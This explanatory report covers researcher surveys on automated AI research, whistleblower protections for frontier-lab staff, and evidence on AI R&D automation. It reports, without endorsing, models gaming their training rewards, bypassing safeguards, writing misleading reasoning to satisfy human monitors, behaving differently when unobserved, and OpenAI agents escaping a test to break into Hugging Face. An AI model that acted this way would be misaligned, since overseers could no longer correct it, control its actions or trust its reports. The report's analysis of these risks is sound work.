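In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about self-improving AI for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviews covered the risks as well as what AI would be able to do in research and what might hold it back, which had been the focus of two earlier studies with eight and five participants.

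Twenty of the 25 interview participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, participants also feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

However, 16 of the 25 participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, citing technical constraints such as a shortage of computing power. At least 11 of them must also have ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks. Field and colleagues defined automated research systems broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. That includes the weak form of self-improvement, in which people still direct the work. A participant could therefore regard automated research as dangerous without believing that it would ever run by itself.

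Twenty out of 25 is a poor estimate of how common the fear is among AI researchers in general, because the interviewers did not choose participants at random. They invited 182 people. They found seven of the eventual participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, including one on models that improve without human supervision, and ten through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. They sought out dissenters, but people who had never thought much about the subject had little chance of being included.

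Working alone, Field identified the recurring themes in participants' answers, and Anthropic's model Claude classified their positions on questions such as how serious the risk was. A second person might have classified some of those positions differently.

### Laboratory and university researchers

The study is more useful for comparing laboratory researchers with academics. Most laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. Most participants who expressed little concern about automated research were also academics.

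All seven laboratory researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed self-improvement, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. In universities, raising the subject could damage a researcher's reputation. One doctoral student said anyone who did so risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Participants gave several explanations for the divide. A former laboratory researcher thought insiders had learned from watching one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Others pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for a laboratory, and that laboratories have to impress investors. All three probably play some part. The first would be a reason to give insiders' forecasts more weight and the other two would be reasons to give them less, but the interviews cannot establish how much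 each contributes.

Laboratory staff did not all agree with one another either. One of the seven objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly start working, saying that the change seemed "much more gradual".

Field and colleagues finished their interviews almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and AI Impacts collected its answers even earlier. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the break-in, the technology publication Cybernews ran a smaller poll of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

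Almost two thirds of respondents took the danger seriously, though calling it plausible does not mean assigning it a particular probability. The survey had so few respondents that even a random sample would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points on each figure. Nearly half of the respondents also expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

The poll also shows that the term "recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. Cybernews defined it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which could continue the process with little human intervention. Of the researchers polled, 26.2% thought this already existed, while 35% expected it to take three to 25 years. Some of them may agree about today's models and disagree only about how much human help counts as "little".

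Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped, apparently in the same poll. These results are not comparable with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in 2024, because Cybernews surveyed far fewer people, chose them differently and asked a different question.

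### A slower forecast

Many researchers who worry about AI still expect it to advance more slowly than the laboratories do. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, regularly asks a panel of AI experts for predictions about AI. It also asks members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the great majority of forecasts predicted far less progress than laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence implied. The public expected even less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions.

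The institute asked its panel of experts to predict what share of their fellow panellists would say each of several scenarios best matched the state of AI in 2030. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after criticism. These are different because an expert could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

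*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters saw an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (hardware and algorithms combined) would triple by 2029. If the normal rate is a tenfold gain each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a tripled rate would bring a thousandfold gain a year, or three years of progress in one. Jack Clark of Anthropic, by contrast, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028.

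These forecasts are about different things, and Clark had nine more months of evidence. Both could be right if such a system existed but a shortage of chips kept it from speeding up progress much. Still, anyone who shares Clark's view of what AI will soon be able to do would probably expect a higher chance of acceleration than 8–20%.

The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 holds up, it came 14 years before that date. One early success would not discredit the panel, since a forecast of "by 2040" includes 2026, but it would be a reason not to judge laboratory staff alarmist just because they expect faster progress than the experts do.

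Researchers who expect slower progress may still expect harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more large democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI advanced rapidly. Field and colleagues' participants also named power concentration among their fears.

### What is known of laboratory staff

This evidence gives a much better picture of AI researchers in general than of the people who build frontier models. The AI Impacts team thinks its sample probably underrepresents frontier laboratory staff, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which it drew names. Someone who joined a laboratory and stopped publishing before 2023 would not have been invited. Portfolio gives no separate results for the laboratory staff who did reply.

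Field and colleagues spoke to 11 current and former laboratory researchers. That is enough to show that concern about automated research exists at the laboratories and that opinions vary, but far too few to estimate what proportion of several thousand employees are worried.

Individual estimates don't show how widely researchers share these fears, because the people who give them chose to do so. Besides estimates from Hubinger and Irving, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

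It is also unclear whether safety staff are more worried than capability staff. Field and colleagues list all 11 laboratory participants simply as research scientists, so their study cannot compare the two groups. Safety staff may be more worried because many chose the work because of the danger and spend their days looking for faults. Capability staff may also have reason to worry, since they see each improvement first and know best how much of the research AI already does. Coxon and some of the senior signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* came from pretraining, which is capability work.

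Samuel Marks of Anthropic claimed that more senior employees are more concerned. A survey that recorded each person's seniority and type of work could easily check this. The laboratories have complete staff lists, but an outside body would have to collect the answers, because employees who fear losing influence may not tell their employer what they think. The survey would also need a far higher response rate than AI Impacts achieved. If 80% of staff replied and half of them put the risk at 10% or more, the share of all staff who did so would be between 40% and 60%, whatever the others believed.

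## What can an employee disclose, and what protects those who do?

Employees of frontier laboratories can usually say in public that they fear what they are building, but they can rarely describe the evidence because their contracts require them to keep most of it secret. American law gives little protection to someone who reveals a danger when no rule has been broken.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Karl Koch distinguishes between internal reports to an employer, external reports to a regulator, and public reports, such as through the press. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports concerned laboratory staff. Most of the warnings described so far were public, the kind that gets the least legal protection.

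### Confidentiality, equity and criticism

A confidentiality agreement covers information, such as the design of a model or the results of an internal test. A non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, even criticism based only on widely known facts. Coxon's confidentiality agreement kept him from giving the figures behind Anthropic's chart, and a non-disparagement agreement could also have stopped him from accusing the company of gambling with people's lives.

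Laboratories pay their staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages. According to The Information, people leaving OpenAI used to have to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign an agreement that would have bound him for life, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

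After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. OpenAI soon removed the clause from its standard departure papers and told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the agreements they had signed, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate the old policy.

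These changes made it safer to criticise OpenAI after leaving, but did not affect confidentiality or the equity that an employee has yet to earn. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, meaning it can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. An employee who expects to become rich by staying another two years therefore has a good reason to keep quiet, even if free to criticise the company after leaving.

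It is hard to know how common restrictive terms are elsewhere, because people who have signed an agreement with such terms may not be free to show it to anyone. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to AI companies' "alleged use" of severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage whistleblowers.

### A danger that breaks no law

Congress tends to write whistleblower laws after a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues note that the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. These laws can protect an employee who reports that a laboratory has deceived its investors, but they generally do not protect one who warns that a new model could escape from its test environment, because training such a model is usually legal. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained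 of this gap in 2024.

Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the attack on Hugging Face. They consider it unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had realised beforehand that a model could break out and had told a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only for government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, although New York's goes further.

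Lawmakers can protect employees who warn of a danger even when the company has broken no law. One objection is that a court can decide whether a company broke a rule more easily than whether a model is dangerous, which even experts dispute. Companies may also fear that staff will reveal trade secrets whenever they disagree with a decision. Lawmakers can address both problems by requiring a reasonable belief and limiting who may receive the information, as the laws below do.

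Even with a suitable law, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. Other employees probably can't either, and some may decide not to risk raising concerns themselves.

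### Three sets of rules

California and the European Union have rules that can protect people who report dangers from AI, and the US Congress is considering a federal law.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
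| What can they report? | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the EU's AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could allow the theft of advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Who can they tell? | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | Their employer or the authorities, and in limited circumstances the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues able to act |

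California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The act covers much of a laboratory's safety staff but probably leaves out most capability staff.

The clause also protects only disclosures about a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

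SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. Developers must update the person who made the report every month, and their own officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity may be hard to preserve in practice. If only five people have seen the results of an experiment, anyone who reads a detailed complaint about it can guess that one of those five wrote it.

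The EU directive covers many more people. They can go straight to an authority, and can speak publicly if the authorities fail to act in time or if a breach poses an imminent danger to the public. Koch said the directive would apply to the AI Act from August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. The tool lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

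The EU's whistleblower directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, so neglecting a known danger could count as a breach. But most of the act's duties concern products on the European market, and a model that a laboratory uses only internally may fall outside them. The directive also works through the employment laws of EU countries, which may be little help to someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

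### The proposed federal act

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. Its most important phrase concerns a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger does not have to involve illegal conduct or a minimum number of deaths. But the reference to a failure to respond could leave it unclear whether the act protects the first person to report a danger, before managers have had time to react.

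An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue the company in federal court and request a jury trial. The bill takes its burden of proof from an aviation law. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This standard would help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, in which the two sides give different reasons for the decision.

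An employee who won their case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first, so a non-disparagement agreement could not remove the protection for telling Congress about a danger. But the act would offer no financial reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting securities fraud, as The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out.

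The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. Objections stopped several other technology and spending bills that week, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

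The Legal 500 described the act as still pending on 5 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress first passes it or includes its protections in another law. The defence bill may be the best remaining chance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still trying to add unrelated rules on chip exports to that bill at the end of November.

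Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* quotes Grassley as saying that AI whistleblowers have already come to him to "say that things aren't right".

### How the rules would apply to a capability researcher

In a hypothetical case, a researcher on a pretraining team in San Francisco believes that an unreleased model behaves worse when it does not expect anyone to check its work. Her company is using the model to run experiments for its successor. Her managers know this and consider their monitoring adequate, and she sees no legal breach.

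SB 53 probably does not protect a researcher whose job is to make models more capable. If she moved to a team that assesses risks, she would still need reasonable cause to believe that the danger she reports could lead to an incident large enough to count as catastrophic. She would not have to prove it, but a few strange test results might not be enough.

She may also be wrong that nobody has broken the law. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If her company failed to report such an incident, she could report that failure as a breach of state law. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who do this, whatever their job. She would probably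 need a lawyer to judge whether the model's behaviour qualified.

She could also contact the AI Office anonymously, though it might have no power over a model that her company has not released in Europe. Anonymity would be her main protection, since a European court could do little to restore her job in California.

The proposed federal act would suit her case much better. It covers capability staff, and she could tell her managers, a regulator or a member of Congress. Her main difficulty would be meeting the "specific" requirement. A general fear that self-improving AI will escape human control would probably not be enough, but a record of the model evading a particular safeguard in a particular experiment might be. Her managers would answer that they had responded appropriately, but the act would protect her even if they were right, as long as her belief was reasonable.

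If the company dismissed an employee earning $500,000 a year and she won her job back two years later, she would be entitled to $2 million in back pay, twice her lost salary, plus interest. Kokotajlo had about that much at stake in equity alone. The employee might have lost much more in unvested shares, and a court would have to decide how much of that loss the company owed her.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her if she posted her results on X, gave them to a reporter, or shared them privately with a former colleague. Someone who left the company last year may understand the experiment better than any regulator, but is now an outsider, and showing them the results would probably breach her confidentiality agreement. They can safely discuss opinions and published work. Zarkesh's many conversations after he left Anthropic show that such informal contact is possible. It may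 help a researcher decide what to do, but the former colleague has no power to investigate.

### Do staff know and trust the company channels?

Many employees would first raise a concern within their own company. Three quarters of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

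OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. Transformer criticises the policy as too general about the protections employees can expect. Employees' reports also go through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if a dispute followed. This gives employees reason to doubt that the lawyers will investigate honestly, although they can.

In November 2025, Anthropic kept its whistleblowing policy private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that the company had three main internal channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality protections. Anthropic told the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that its policy also protected external reporting and prohibited retaliation. It has since published the policy. Google DeepMind has disclosed that it has an internal policy, but when AIWI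 assessed Anthropic's change, it was one of four major AI companies, out of six, that still kept their policies private.

AIWI's ratings measure only how much a company discloses, so a company that publishes a poor policy could rate higher than one that keeps an excellent policy private. When AIWI compared the six companies, none had published results such as the number of reports received or how many employees left after making one. Those figures would be better evidence of whether a reporting channel works than the policy itself.

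AIWI has also surveyed frontier laboratory staff. According to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. All respondents wanted companies to publish their policies.

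Labenz gives no number of respondents in this summary, and AIWI's contacts probably include many people who already worry about their employers, so the percentages may not hold for laboratory staff in general. Still, an employee could easily be unaware of a policy. One respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took a course on internal whistleblowing. If that is common, employees could be seen as potential troublemakers just for learning the rules.

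Labenz, who donates to AIWI, has personal reasons for supporting it. When he helped test GPT-4 before its release, he thought the testing project was inadequate and OpenAI's early safety measures were ineffective. By his account, OpenAI removed him from the project because he took his concerns to its board.

AIWI's Third Opinion service is for people who are unsure whether their concern is serious. An insider contacts AIWI anonymously, and it helps find independent experts who can answer a question without learning confidential details or where the person works. The answer may be only general, because whether a model's behaviour is alarming often depends on the exact test, which the insider cannot describe. AIWI can also connect people with organisations that provide free legal advice.

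When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

### The Axios report of November 2026

Some insiders avoid these channels and speak to reporters anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released.

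The sources said that in internal tests these models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control, for two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. Second, researchers check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but the most advanced models reportedly showed less of this reasoning or gave misleading versions that would satisfy a human monitor.

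Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that their companies would put profit before safety. These judgements about other people's motives are even harder to check than the claims about models.

The sources disagreed about the remedy. Some insiders believed that researchers could still find ways to control the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Another proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only more limited products based on them.

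Keeping models internal would make it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it would do little about self-improvement. A laboratory could still use its best models to build their successors, and fewer outsiders could examine them. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. In the replies Mills published, neither company denied that its employees were worried.

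Outsiders cannot tell how many employees share these fears. Mills spoke to people inside and outside the companies, but did not report how many worked at each company or whether they were safety or capability staff. In July, about 16,000 people on LinkedIn listed OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer. Even if Mills had spoken to 30 of them, that would be about one in 530, so the claim about "many employees" depends on how well the sources know their colleagues' opinions.

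The claims about the models are just as hard to check. A model described as impossible to contain in a test might have escaped once from a weak barrier or repeatedly from a strong one. Outsiders would need to know how the test worked, how often the model escaped and whether the company had left safeguards off, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Mills also quotes a researcher who said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The researcher was predicting what will happen if companies keep making models smarter. Mills notes that internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

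Named people do support some of the report. Coxon had said that models recognise when researchers are testing them. In September, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). Mills also mentions that an Anthropic mathematician, with the help of an unreleased model, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If the proof is correct, it shows how capable the model is, but not whether anyone can control it.

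The story became less precise as other outlets repeated it. Wright attributed the fears to "rank-and-file employees", although Mills had not given her sources' rank. He also wrote that some researchers believed people could always outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became. Mills had reported only that some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Daily Sabah kept closer to her wording.

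Mills's sources may have had good reason to leave out the details that would let others check their claims. A description of one experiment could reveal who had talked, and no American law described above would protect an employee who gave it to a reporter. A regulator could receive the test records in confidence and have experts examine them. But according to The Cognitive Revolution, none of the insiders in AIWI's survey was confident that regulators would understand their concerns, let alone act on them effectively.

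## Does the evidence support the warnings?

The warnings contain three claims: AI is taking over AI research, this will sharply accelerate progress, and human control is failing to keep up. Published evidence partly supports the first and third. The predicted acceleration is untested, because no laboratory has yet handed its research over to AI, and current measurements show little sign of it. Most of the evidence comes from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

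### Is AI taking over AI research?

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Company leaders have quoted 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. Neither figure measures who decided what the code should do.

It is much harder to say how far this has raised productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March, it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from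 automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People can even misjudge the direction of the effect. An influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August.

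| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Roughly two thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without people | None |

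The share at AL4 was below 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to derive the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude helped grade how much of the work it had led. The ratings may still be accurate, but checking them would require an outside evaluator to rate a sample of the same records.

At AL4, a person still sets the task and watches over it, so a headline about the index, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could wrongly suggest that a quarter of the research runs by itself. The share of work Claude leads is also a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. If that 26% took no time and everything else went on as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

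OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. According to OpenAI, its automated research intern can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the company reports that in the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, which probably excludes many of the vaguer ones. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

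OpenAI's researchers rely on agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company had far more computing power than in 2025. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the company's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

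The work left to people is mostly deciding what to try and which results to believe. Anthropic has also tested Claude models on these decisions, by showing them the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and asking what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is informative, but the 64% by itself is little evidence of whether Claude has better judgement than the staff, because it covers only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

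In another Anthropic experiment, agents designed every step of a research project on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision it closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

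In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an independent group, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), removed the scoring rules. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data a model receives. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question and additional computing power for experiments. They could search the web, but the answers were not online. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

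The experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own first attempts, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agents also consulted an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and identified many of the faults the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

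The agents did much better at engineering. They fixed faulty equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, with human help on only a few technical and logistical problems. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw the same strengths and most of the same failures.

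Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research, and newer models have appeared since.

The study matters less if laboratories can make progress without this kind of originality. Anthropic argues that they mostly can. It says ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge not knowing how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. The evidence therefore partly supports the claim that AI is taking over AI research. It is strong for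 coding and for running experiments towards a fixed goal, but weak for choosing the goal.

### Will progress accelerate sharply?

A laboratory can write more code and run more experiments without improving its models any faster. Predicting an acceleration requires knowing how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, attempts a rough estimate. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI makes progress speed up even if a company adds no people or chips. This could happen without AI doing all the research.

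Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

- The returns to research, which correspond to r in the model described earlier. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the staff and computing power devoted to research have also roughly tripled, so r is about 1.
- The gain in capability from more efficient algorithms. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
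- The gain in research effort from each extra point of capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

If r is 1, progress accelerates by itself only if doubling efficiency more than doubles research effort. Over 4.5 points, each point would have to add about 15%.

To see how close laboratories are to progress that keeps accelerating, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet was released in February 2025, when nobody had convincingly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported in the survey, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by a little under half, which is too little to sustain that acceleration. Reaching 15% per point would have required a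 ninefold gain in productivity.

Even 9% is likely too high, because staff probably overestimated their gains and labour is only one of the things research needs. If their productivity had only doubled, the figure would be about 4%. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the recent rate could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

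The threshold depends heavily on how quickly algorithms are improving. The paper lists several estimates of that rate but uses only one. The other estimates give very different results in the same formula, with research inputs still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research effort each point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
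| 3 times (initial training, the paper's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a more recent estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, and the acceleration would already have begun. The finding that laboratories have not reached the threshold therefore depends on which estimate is used. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than any estimate based on older data.

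An acceleration could also begin and then stop. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But if AI made half of the computation in a training run 52 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole run would still take just over half as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which fades unless AI also learns to improve the difficult parts. They expect AI to accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and think its wider abilities might not keep pace.

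If AI were already speeding up progress sharply, new models should be improving faster than before. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that they are, based on Anthropic's own capability scores for Mythos Preview, though its opening gives a lower figure of half a year's progress in two months. The post raises the question of whether this was the start of a faster trend, but a single model cannot establish that. A jump of that size could also come from using much more computing power on one model.

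Later results suggest it was not the start of a much faster trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024. Because each point represents a proportional gain, a steady rise means rapid exponential progress at a roughly constant rate.

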